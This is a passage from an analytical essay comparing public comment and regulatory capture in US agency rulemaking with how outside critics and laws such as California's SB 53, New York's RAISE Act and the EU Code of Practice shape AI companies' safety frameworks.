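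Spangher and colleagues connect the table to information capture, in which a group comes to dominate by supplying more technical material than others can read or answer. Industry mostly writes about costs, which agencies must weigh for major rules, and law firms mostly write about legal authority, which agencies can't safely ignore. Spangher and colleagues say individuals dilute their influence by spreading their comments across many concerns.

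The table supports only part of that account. Government bodies and expert organizations spread their claims more evenly than individuals, who rarely write about costs, law or scientific methods. The table doesn't show which arguments succeeded. In Shapiro's much smaller sample, economic and legal comments both succeeded less often than average. If industry and law firms have an advantage, it probably isn't just because they choose economic and legal arguments.

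Individuals can still be experts. Nearly one in ten individual comments had technical content, such as a reference to a statute or a specific provision. A nurse or a pilot may know something the agency doesn't about how a rule would work in practice.

AI could make technical comments easier to write. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models, up to GPT-5, to comment on proposed rules, and compared the results with people's comments. Only about 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one a person had made. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on fewer than half. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and it rarely argued from experience.

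A low match doesn't necessarily mean a comment is bad, because a claim that nobody else made could be a useful new point. Much stronger models have also come out since. But a model can't supply a company's accident records or a patient's experience unless somebody gives them to it.

### Mass comment campaigns

In a mass comment campaign, an organization writes a letter and asks its supporters to send copies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) summarizes a study of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. Environmental groups sponsored more of these campaigns than all other sponsors combined. The typical campaign produced about 400 letters, but a few produced hundreds of thousands. The letters averaged 223 words.

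The researchers compared 720 of these campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organizations wrote themselves. The EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organizations' comments. On average, though, it referred to each organization's comment 14 times and to each campaign only three times.

They then checked whether the final rules had changed as the commenters asked. They looked at which companies and substances each rule covered, what outcomes it required, when it took effect, and how companies had to monitor and report. The changes matched the requests 42% of the time for organizations' comments and 26% of the time for campaigns.

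The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that agencies pay more attention to technical, legal and analytical arguments. That may be right, but the two groups also asked for different things. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies often wanted fewer requirements or more time. Agencies can usually push back a deadline more easily than they can tighten a standard, so the campaigns might have succeeded less often even with excellent letters.

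Judge-Lord also points out that one organization may use both tactics on the same rule. The Sierra Club's lawyers may send a long technical comment while its digital team collects form letters. To learn whether the form letters helped the lawyers, one has to compare how coalitions do with and without a campaign, rather than compare the letters with the technical comment.

Judge-Lord made that comparison and found little evidence that campaigns help. Results varied with the statistical method, and coalitions of public interest groups did worse when they ran campaigns. The letters probably didn't backfire. Public interest groups also use campaigns to recruit members and raise money, so they may run them on rules they expect to lose. Many of the losing campaigns opposed Trump administration proposals, which the administration had little wish to change.

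Letters might instead work through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed the national Do Not Call list, officials expected the telemarketing industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in support, which officials told Judge-Lord "scared off" those members. Congress passed a law the next year confirming the agency's authority to run the list. The letters protected a proposal that the agency already wanted. But Congress can also help a rule's opponents. When the same agency proposed rules for funeral homes and used-car dealers, the businesses complained to their representatives, and Congress made the agency back down.

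The statistical evidence that support from Congress helps commenters is weaker than the stories. Judge-Lord says in the summary that coalitions do better when they mobilize more members of Congress. But in the chapter's analysis, each additional supportive member is associated with a gain of less than 0.01 points on the scale from −2 to 2, which could easily be due to chance. When Judge-Lord compared the same organization's results across different rules, support from Congress made no clear difference either.

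### Which critics of AI frameworks fit the pattern

Commenters are most likely to influence a US agency's final rule if they give detailed reasons for changing particular provisions, offer information the agency lacks, and want roughly what the agency already wants. Having allies from different kinds of organizations probably helps.

Among the critics of AI safety frameworks, SaferAI fits the first part of this description well, because its suggestions make clear which part of a company's framework SaferAI wants changed. METR's comparison also sticks closely to the text of the frameworks, and METR's own tests of models may give it evidence that a company would find useful.

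The Future of Life Institute fits less well, because some of its advice is quite general. It also wants Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their stronger pledges to pause. That makes it like a commenter who opposes a proposed rule, and opponents did much worse than supporters in Judge-Lord's sample. SaferAI faces the same difficulty when it asks a company for a limit the company doesn't want.

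The main advantage of a business that comments on a regulation is that it has information the regulator needs. A chemical company knows what a new safety test would cost it, and the EPA needs that information to write a workable rule. None of these critics has that advantage, because the company that writes a safety framework already knows its own costs and has seen its own test results, which the critic usually has not. An outside critic is more likely to know something the company doesn't in a field such as biosecurity, where much of the expertise lies outside AI companies.

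Open letters and petitions to AI companies are closer to mass comment campaigns. If the Do Not Call case is a guide, they may have more effect on legislators than on the people writing the framework.

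## How insiders shape a text before and around public comment

By the time the public can comment on a US rule, the companies it will cover have often been talking to the agency for years. They can also lobby the White House after the comment period closes. In rulemakings where researchers could count these contacts, industry had far more than public interest groups. It is harder to show that the contacts changed the rules, and harder still to show that they made the rules worse for the public.

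### What counts as capture

Capture means steering a rule toward a regulated party's interest and away from the public's. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition by the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Under their definition, this must happen "consistently or repeatedly", so one favor to one company wouldn't count, and the industry must bring it about on purpose.

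Anyone who alleges regulatory capture needs a standard for what the public interest required. They have to show that the rule moved away from that standard toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. Few studies show all of this. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that researchers have mostly found correlations and have struggled to show that capture exists or how far it goes.

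A rule that matches an industry's wishes isn't proof that the industry captured the agency. Suppose airlines ask for an extra year to install new equipment, and the agency agrees. The final rule would look the same whether the agency gave in to pressure or learned that the only manufacturer can't deliver any sooner.

### Before the proposal

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from sources like coke ovens and boat factories. For each industry, the EPA had to find the plants with the lowest emissions and base a limit for the rest on their performance. It spent an average of almost four years on each rule before publishing a proposal, and the industry held much of the technical detail the agency needed.

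The EPA recorded many of its early contacts in the docket, although the law didn't require it to. Law students counted these contacts and the later comments, and the researchers tracked the challenges to the final rules.

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
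| Final rules challenged by one side only | 9 | 4 |

The gap was widest before the proposal, when industry had about 120 informal contacts for every one from a public interest group. (The paper gives a ratio of 170, which doesn't match its averages.) State regulators averaged nine contacts. The EPA and companies exchanged another 86 written communications per rule through formal requests for information. The gap was much smaller when groups challenged final rules, and both sides filed challenges to seven more rules.

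The EPA often started these conversations itself, initiating more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry. Wagner and colleagues cite an EPA official who told the scholar Cary Coglianese in an interview that without industry's help the agency would end up "writing rules that are ridiculous".

A company can use that need to draft part of the rule. One corporate official told Coglianese about spending roughly nine months on a 300-page document that contained a draft regulation, a preamble and technical data. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact".

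Public interest groups may not know the EPA has begun work on a rule, because they don't receive its requests for information. But these groups did affect when the rules came out. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, argues that these groups work through the courts because they can't afford to take part in the technical work. The deadlines may have weakened the rules, since an agency in a hurry depends more on companies that already have the data.

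Nobody outside the EPA can see what it would have proposed without the early contacts, so the effect of those contacts is unknown. The effect of the comments is easier to study. Of the significant changes that the EPA made after comment, 83% weakened the rule in some way. The agency rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one. These figures are rough because the students who classified the changes sometimes disagreed and couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones.

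Shapiro suspected that some agencies expect this pressure and propose stricter rules than they want. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA could protect the public this way. A court considers each disputed provision separately, so the EPA can't defend a poorly supported one by calling the whole rule a fair compromise. The agency also can't predict how many objections it will get, and it made more weakening changes to the rules that drew more industry comments.

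The best evidence that some of the rules were too weak comes from the courts. Judges ruled on challenges to six of them, and environmental groups won five of those cases. The judges compared the rules with what Congress had required, so this standard for the public interest doesn't depend on a researcher's opinion. But groups choose which rules to challenge, so the five wins are little evidence about the other 85 rules. A court ruling also doesn't show that industry caused the EPA's mistake.

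Early influence can also be public. Agencies sometimes publish an advance notice inviting anyone to comment before they draft a proposal. Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, studied 36 Transportation Department rules that began this way, analyzing almost 500 early comments and interviewing officials. They concluded that early commenters strongly influenced what the department went on to regulate and helped to stop regulations those commenters didn't want.

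If an early commenter gets a requirement into the proposal, researchers who compare the proposal with the final rule will attribute that requirement to the agency.

### Meetings while agencies draft

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left many of the definitions to regulators, and banks could gain or lose a lot from those choices. Five agencies published logs of their meetings about the rule, which US agencies don't usually have to do at this stage.

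Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used those logs to count contacts from July 2010 until the agencies published their proposal in October 2011. Financial firms, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for 93.1% of them. Banks and other financial institutions had 351 contacts. Unions, advocacy groups, the rule's two Senate sponsors and Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chair who had devised it, had 31 combined, compared with 27 for JPMorgan Chase alone.

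These figures count attendees rather than meetings, so one large meeting can add many contacts. Representatives of 27 financial institutions came to a single meeting between a trade association and the SEC, and four unions at another SEC meeting counted as four contacts. Both sides therefore had fewer separate meetings than contacts. Advocates mostly came in groups, whereas Goldman Sachs's chief executive met the SEC's chair with only two of the agency's senior staff present.

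Public comments were less lopsided than meetings. Before the agencies drafted the rule, a council of financial regulators requested comments for a study of it and received about 8,000. Copies of one form letter made up 91% of them, and the other letters from individuals averaged only 86 words. But advocacy, research and labor groups sent 14 letters that averaged 3,465 words, nearly as long as those from financial institutions. The financial industry sent about 60 letters, roughly four times as many as these groups, but had more than thirteen times as many contacts at meetings.

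Rivalry within an industry can give an agency opposing views even when few advocates turn up. Krawiec found, however, that hedge funds mostly worried about losing banks' investments in their funds and asked for a narrow reading of the rule, although they compete with banks' trading desks and might have supported a strict rule. Large investors, whom the rule's sponsors wanted to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part.

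Krawiec's study ends with the proposed rule, so it can't show whether the lobbying worked. Most industry visitors wanted to know how the rule would apply to their own business, and they usually hoped it wouldn't ban what they were doing. An agency may need some of those conversations to write a workable definition, but it would learn more from them if someone who knew the business and wanted a strict rule were also present.

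### Changes after the comment period

Before most agencies can publish a significant final rule, they must send it for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. By then, they have written their answers to the public comments. Outside groups can ask to meet OIRA's staff during the review. OIRA can't formally order a change, but it can hold up the rule, so agencies usually make the changes it suggests.

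In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied 1,526 final rules reviewed by OIRA, the White House regulatory office, between 2005 and mid-2011. Groups lobbied on only 126 of them. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text each agency sent to OIRA with the version it later published. For the lobbied rules they could analyze, the two versions differed by 18% on average, though half the rules changed by 11% or less.

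Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional group was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional industry-only meeting with 2.3 points more. They found no clear relationship between change and meetings attended only by public interest groups.

The estimate for public interest groups' meetings was larger, at about 5 points, but very imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anything from 1 point less change to 11 points more. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), the two researchers acknowledge that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The study is therefore better evidence that these groups rarely lobbied OIRA unopposed than that they failed to influence it when they did.

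Haeder and Yackee measured how much the text of rules changed, and didn't test whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. The Center for Progressive Reform, which advocates stronger regulation, nonetheless treats their results as evidence that OIRA mainly weakens rules in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. The center had found in 2011 that industry supplied 65% of the participants in OIRA's meetings and public interest groups 12%.

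Two cases illustrate late changes to rules. Drug companies lobbied on a rule that would end an exemption for certain inhalers. One document contained a request for more time for an asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug another year. In the other case, the lobbyist was a union of judges who hear Social Security cases, many of whom had objected to a draft that limited their discretion. The agency turned a mandatory program for scheduling hearings into a three-year pilot and dropped a requirement to process a minimum number of cases each year.

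Even these changes may have had other causes. Contentious rules attract lobbyists, and they also give reviewers more to object to. In the early 2000s, Congress's auditors examined 11 rules that the White House had reviewed. For seven of them, at least some of the White House's recommendations resembled what outside groups had wanted, but the auditors didn't conclude that the groups were responsible.

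Commenters usually first see changes made at this stage when the agency publishes the final rule. They can then ask the agency to reconsider, or sue, but bargaining at that point can leave out people who took part earlier. On an EPA rule about wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups sent comments, but only three groups sued. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund weren't among the three, and the litigation undercut positions they had won during the comment period.

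Agencies also revise rules after finalizing them. The EPA revised about 70% of the air-toxics rules at least once, and most of those revisions didn't go through public comment. Some were probably routine corrections. Wagner and colleagues found no sign of a petition or lawsuit for at least half of the revised rules.

### Information capture

A company can also gain control through the public process itself, by dominating it with a large volume of technical material. Wendy Wagner, who led the air-toxics study, developed the theory of how this happens, called information capture.

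The theory starts from an agency's duty to consider every significant comment. A company has little reason to be brief, because the agency must deal with whatever it sends. Each detailed objection could become part of a lawsuit, so the agency either makes a concession or writes a longer defense. The documents grow, and the issues break into smaller pieces. An environmental group may have the expertise to follow one such rule but not ten. A group that doesn't send detailed comments generally loses the right to raise its objections in court, so the agency has less reason to worry about them.

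A company can swamp an agency with information just by being thorough, without misleading anyone or intending to shut others out. Information capture therefore doesn't fit neatly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the theory on AI policy. They collected 40 US federal dockets on AI, including requests for information and proposed rules. Removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each remaining comment cited.

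Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organization once the researchers had adjusted for length, and only individuals cited fewer. One might expect the opposite if AI companies were overwhelming regulators with research. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which cited websites most often.

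Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. More than half of the self-citations came from 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

For the same number of pages, a university or civil society group typically cites more published research than a company does. This counts against the idea that companies dominate AI dockets with research that nobody else can match. But Wagner's theory is largely about volume, which Tran and colleagues held constant. In their results, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. So a business that wrote twice as much as a civil society group would cite roughly as many sources in total, and officials would have twice as much to read from the business.

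Citations also leave out much of what companies know, because a company that describes its own test results or costs may not cite anything. Its trade association may supply the formal sources instead. Associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as businesses did and 2.3 times as many government sources, so officials may get a well-documented industry case even if each company's letter cites few sources.

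Tran and colleagues say that public comments *alone* don't seem to be a means of information capture, and note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also couldn't test whether citations influenced regulators, because many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation.

Because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources, Tran and colleagues describe them as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options that officials consider. That seems generous, since a group can cite court cases, research and news reports that all support the same demand. The study also didn't examine how commenters used each source.

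### Drafting Europe's AI code

The European Union's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a closer parallel to a safety framework. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and one chapter deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts for comment in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code came out in July 2025.

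The Commission also invited companies that develop the models to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. It said it would give the other participants minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, alleged in 2025 that this arrangement gave large technology companies privileged access and helped them weaken the Code.

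Critics could point, for example, to the change in how discrimination was treated. Earlier drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did some members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act. The final Code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but discrimination is still not one of the four specific risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

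Companies had special access, and the chairs then narrowed the list of systemic risks in a draft, which would mean less work for the companies. That fits the allegation, but it doesn't show that the workshops caused the change. The chairs may have narrowed the list because the AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and much less capable models can discriminate too. The later, partial reversal suggests that public objections also had some effect, but the chairs could have had their own reasons for that as well.

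The Commission's argument for the workshops is similar to the EPA's reason for calling companies early. The chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the tests a draft required. They could have asked with independent testers present, though companies might then have been less willing to discuss confidential details.

### When the company writes the rule

An AI company writes its own safety framework, whereas banks and chemical companies have to influence rules that someone else writes. If capture just means that a regulated party steers a rule toward its own interest, every framework could be called captured from its first draft, and the term no longer helps distinguish good frameworks from bad ones.

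The rules an AI company writes for itself can still be useful, because the company has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and knows its models better than an outsider would. A regulator that didn't understand how to test a model might demand tests that reveal very little, much as the EPA official feared writing ridiculous rules.

The same knowledge would let a company choose limits that don't constrain it. Suppose it expects its next model to score 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If it requires extra safeguards at a score of 50, it will have to add them, but if it sets the threshold at 70, it can release the model without them. Someone who sees only the published threshold can't tell whether the company chose 70 because the danger starts there or because it expected the model to score lower.

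For safety frameworks, it makes more sense to ask whether commercial interests inside the company repeatedly override the framework's stated safety purpose. The insiders here are the executives, product teams, lawyers and safety staff who work on the text, along with the investors and large customers who can pressure them. They may disagree, and the safety staff may not have the final say. An outside reviewer who depends on the company for access can also become a partial insider, with a reason to soften criticism.

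This kind of capture would be even harder to prove than the kind in rulemaking. Judges could compare the EPA's rules with the Clean Air Act, but a critic of a framework often has to compare it with the company's stated aims or an earlier version. The critic may be able to show that a commitment weakened between versions, but finding out why is much harder. Researchers could study the Volcker Rule because agencies had logged who met with them. The equivalent for a framework would be a record of which executive, team or investor asked for each change, and a company has little incentive to publish one.

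Timing is also worse for outsiders in one way, because companies usually publish only finished frameworks. All of the drafting therefore resembles the period before an EPA proposal, when public interest groups averaged less than one contact per rule. A company can partly make up for this by revising often. Each published version then works somewhat like a proposal for the next one, provided that someone at the company reads the criticism before the next draft is finished.

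In Wagner's theory of information capture, companies overwhelm the author of a rule with technical material. An AI company writes its own safety plan, and it can overwhelm its critics instead, for instance by publishing hundreds of pages of test results that a small nonprofit has no time to check. It may mean well, since critics often ask for more disclosure. SaferAI's researchers assessed twelve frameworks in detail, but checking whether twelve companies' test results support their claims would take far more work. Publishing less wouldn't solve the problem, because critics would then lack the evidence they need to check the company's claims.

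The more familiar kind of capture becomes possible again when governments base laws on these frameworks, as California did with SB 53. A company that has published a detailed framework before lawmakers start work is in a similar position to the official who sent the EPA a 300-page draft. Lawmakers might borrow from the framework because it is good, or because nobody else has given them anything as complete. A weak threshold that outside critics haven't challenged by then could end up in the law.

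## The duty to answer comments, and what the law asks of AI companies

A court can strike down a US agency's rule if the agency ignored a serious objection to the proposal. AI companies face no similar risk when they write safety frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for the largest developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but none requires a company to answer its critics.

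### How agencies came to owe an answer

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider comments and give reasons for the final rule, but it doesn't require the agency to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges added the duty to reply.

In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies began making much more policy through rules, and the people affected began suing. The Act lets a court strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency's reasoning was inadequate. Judges found it hard to assess that reasoning when the agency hadn't answered a strong objection. In a 1977 case, a federal appeals court held that an agency couldn't leave "vital questions" raised by important comments "completely unanswered".

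For decades, courts treated an agency's failure to answer comments as a sign of poor reasoning. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, saying that the Act itself requires an answer: an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

The case concerned whether an agency needs a new round of notice-and-comment to change its interpretation of one of its own regulations. The Court ruled that it doesn't, partly because judges shouldn't invent procedures that Congress left out. The Court mentioned the duty to respond to comments only in passing, even though Congress had arguably left that out too. Levin doubts that the Court will reverse itself on that duty. Most agencies were already answering comments, and appeals courts have relied on the sentence without hesitation.

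Judges have also limited how far a final rule can differ from the proposal. In *The Commenting Power*, Kochan (2018) explains that an agency can adopt its proposal or a "logical outgrowth" of it. For example, a proposal to inspect equipment monthly could probably become a rule to inspect it every two months, because readers could see that the interval was open to debate. If the agency banned the equipment instead, the equipment's owners would have had no warning and could challenge the rule. This limit protects commenters from surprises, but it also gives the agency a reason to turn down a bold suggestion, since accepting it might mean restarting the process.

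Kochan's main example is a rule that excused many farms from reporting hazardous gases from animal waste. The EPA had changed its position after reading the comments, but a court struck the rule down in 2017 because the agency hadn't taken one of the objections seriously enough.

A commenter can't sue just because the agency ignored the comment. According to Levin, the person suing has to show that the rule causes some concrete harm. The objection must normally have come up during the rulemaking, but the person suing need not have raised it. A company harmed by the rule could therefore rely on a point from a university's letter even if the company never commented, while the university might have no right to sue.

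### Which comments need an answer

The duty covers only "significant" comments. Courts often say a comment is significant if it is relevant and the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document.

Judges can still disagree about whether a comment needs an answer. A Treasury regulation set conditions on tax deductions for landowners who permanently give up the right to develop their land. A conservation group warned that one condition, about who gets the money if the land is later sold, might discourage landowners from donating these rights. One appeals court held that the Treasury had answered too briefly, while another held that the comment was too general to need an answer.

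In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put an EPA plan on hold because the agency hadn't given a reasoned reply to an objection. The plan, which aimed to control air pollution that drifts across state lines, was meant to cover 23 states, but legal disputes cut that to about half. Industry groups argued that it wouldn't be cost-effective with fewer states. The dissenting justices found only one comment, among a huge number, that had raised this problem, and they thought it was ambiguous. They also thought the supposed mistake probably hadn't affected the EPA's decision.

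Decisions like this encourage agencies to answer everything, which takes time. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, a 2026 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, calls the judges' additions a "litigation trap", because an agency must read every comment to be sure it hasn't missed one that a court will later find important. Levin accepts that the duty slows agencies and that judges sometimes enforce it badly, but still thinks it is worth having.

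Agencies can skip the comment period if they have a good reason, such as an emergency. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that between 2013 and early 2025 agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without first publishing a proposal, except in the pandemic years, when they issued more. In many of these cases the agency issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Agencies requested comments on 99% of the interim final rules GAO reviewed.

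An AI company's safety framework is probably more like an interim final rule than an ordinary proposed rule, because critics see the framework and the interim rule only once they are in use. One appeals court tried to make sure that such late comments counted by asking whether the agency had kept an open mind. It held against two departments the fact that they had changed nothing after receiving comments. The Supreme Court rejected the open-mind test in 2020.

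Levin also dislikes the test, because it might push an agency to make changes just to satisfy a judge. Courts should instead check whether the agency gave good answers to the significant comments. Judging AI companies by how much they revise their plans after criticism would create the same problem, because a company could do well by rewording a few paragraphs.

### Answers that come without changes

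Commenters generally want the rule to change, but the duty to answer only gets them a reply. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) measured replies and changes separately in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love tracked changes in the binding text, which excludes the preamble, using software that compares the meaning of passages. Roughly two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they rejected, particularly ones from well-resourced groups.

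Love argues that agencies cite comments mainly to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they wanted. An agency can then answer a comment instead of changing its policy.

Other research fits this account. In Shapiro's sample, legal objections got long replies but led to few changes, as one would expect if agencies were preparing for lawsuits. Commenters may be preparing for lawsuits too. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interest groups sent enormous comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation.

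But the two-thirds figure doesn't by itself show that agencies weren't listening, because the rejected comments may have deserved it. Suppose that for every commenter who wants a stricter limit, another wants a looser one. The agency can satisfy at most one of each pair, so if it cites both, at least half of its citations will be to commenters who didn't get the change they wanted. If a third of the remaining requests are impractical or illegal, the share rises to two-thirds, even though the agency has accepted every good suggestion.

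Love found that agencies often cite well-resourced groups whose requests they reject, which is the more suspicious part of the result. Agencies may do this because those groups can afford to sue, but the groups' comments also tend to be more detailed, which gives agencies more to answer.

Some evidence supports this more innocent explanation. In a survey that Tran and colleagues mention, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Kinnard's results on the SEC and Congress support the same explanation. Neither study tests Love's argument well. Members of Congress rarely sue over a rule, so the SEC had little reason to build a legal defense against them, and former regulators may give a flattering account of how they worked. A better test would compare equally detailed comments from groups that could and couldn't afford a lawsuit.

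The duty might also provide most of its benefit before anyone comments. In 2011 Congress considered a bill that would have made agencies discuss a fixed checklist of issues in every rulemaking. The American Bar Association's administrative law section opposed it, arguing that commenters would reliably raise whatever mattered and that "agencies anticipate the comments" because they know this.

If that is right, studies that compare proposals with final rules miss much of the benefit. Two agencies might each start with ten mistakes in a draft. The first expects tough comments and fixes nine before publishing. The second publishes all ten and then fixes five in response to comments. The second looks much more responsive, even though the first has the better rule.

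Fear of a lawsuit could also lead an agency to write a longer defense of the same draft. Levin and Love don't measure which happens more often, and measuring it would be hard because almost every federal agency has had this duty for decades. Having to write down an answer probably catches some mistakes, and it leaves a public explanation that later critics can check.

### A council that answered its critics and went ahead

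Some private organizations invite comments on draft rules even though the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to them. One is the American Bar Association council that accredits US law schools. In most states, people can't take the bar exam without a degree from a school the council has accredited.

In early 2026 the council proposed repealing Standard 206, which required law schools to show "a commitment to diversity and inclusion". It gave the public 45 days to comment. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA Legal Ed council votes to repeal diversity and inclusion standard*, 48 of the 50 comments opposed the repeal.

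Some of the objections were detailed. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group, argued that a full repeal was unnecessary because the ABA had already put a revised standard through notice and comment in response to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions.

Higher Ed Dive reports that a May memo from the council's standards committee summarized the main objections to repeal, including the charge that it would be "capitulation to the current federal administration". The committee recommended repeal anyway, and the council agreed. The ABA's House of Delegates voted against the repeal in August, but the council has the final say. MLex's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard* reports that the council confirmed its decision on September 8 by 10 votes to 6.

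The council was under heavy pressure. It needs recognition from the US Department of Education, which had told two other accreditors in March that it would treat any use of racial diversity standards as illegal. The supreme courts of Alabama, Texas and Florida were also moving to end their reliance on the council. The council's chair, Melissa Hart, told Law Week Colorado that state courts had raised their objections independently of the department (*Law school accreditor repeals diversity standard amid federal, state scrutiny*).

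Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Do Notice and Comment Periods’ Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), suspected that most members had made up their minds and that the comment period was "an empty formality". He said it was also possible that the arguments hadn't persuaded them.

It's also possible that members agreed with the objections and voted for repeal anyway. Several praised the aims of the standard. One of them, David Brennen, had opposed repeal but switched after seeing how state courts viewed the standard, though he still disagreed with them. The comments explained why diversity mattered, but they couldn't remove the threat to the council's recognition.

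A legal duty to answer comments probably wouldn't have prevented the repeal of Standard 206, since the committee did answer and gave a reason. The lopsided count also doesn't show that the repeal was a mistake. The council had already suspended the standard, and without recognition it might have lost its power to enforce its other standards. Even after the repeal, a federal advisory committee declined on September 24 to say whether the council should keep its recognition, as Law360 reported in *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue*.

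An AI company could similarly summarize its critics fairly, and even agree with them, but still yield to a government or a large customer that can harm it more than the critics can.

### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its framework requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and what would lead it to update the document. The law mostly lets the company decide what that approach is.

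New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The EU Code, by contrast, is voluntary. It sets no fines itself, but the AI Act does, and those fines can also apply to developers that haven't signed the Code.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Final text July 2025; AI Act fines from August 2026 |
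| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Reasons for changes | Published within 30 days of a material change | Published within 30 days of a material change | A log of what changed and why, for the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

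Under SB 53, a company can redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to send that version to the state automatically.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes a similar arrangement in a federal proposal by OpenAI. The company would write the framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to withhold. An outside auditor would check whether it had followed the framework, but not whether the redactions were justified. Khan suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version with a regulator.

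The EU Code already has something like this. Companies that sign it give the AI Office an unredacted framework, and each update comes with a log of how and why the text changed. Outsiders could use that log too, but companies don't have to publish it in full. The AI Office may therefore get a much better explanation of a change than the critic who asked for it.

None of the three texts requires a company to answer criticism of its framework. SB 53 comes closest because it requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but the justification doesn't have to mention any critic. A company could loosen a threshold and write that the new one "reflects our latest research", even if several biologists had published detailed objections. It wouldn't have to explain leaving a bad threshold unchanged.

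Enforcement is also narrower than in rulemaking. Levin notes that courts reviewing an agency's rule no longer simply take its word that it considered all the comments. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a fine, and the law doesn't set a standard for how good a justification must be. A critic who finds the justification absurd can complain to the attorney general or the press, but can't sue under the law.

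SB 53 does require large developers to answer one group, their employees who work on the most serious safety risks. These employees must have a way to report dangers to the company anonymously, and the company must give whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation. The EU Code suggests collecting feedback from users and talking with affected groups as ways to monitor a model after release. That could alert the company to a problem, but the company wouldn't have to answer an objection to its framework.

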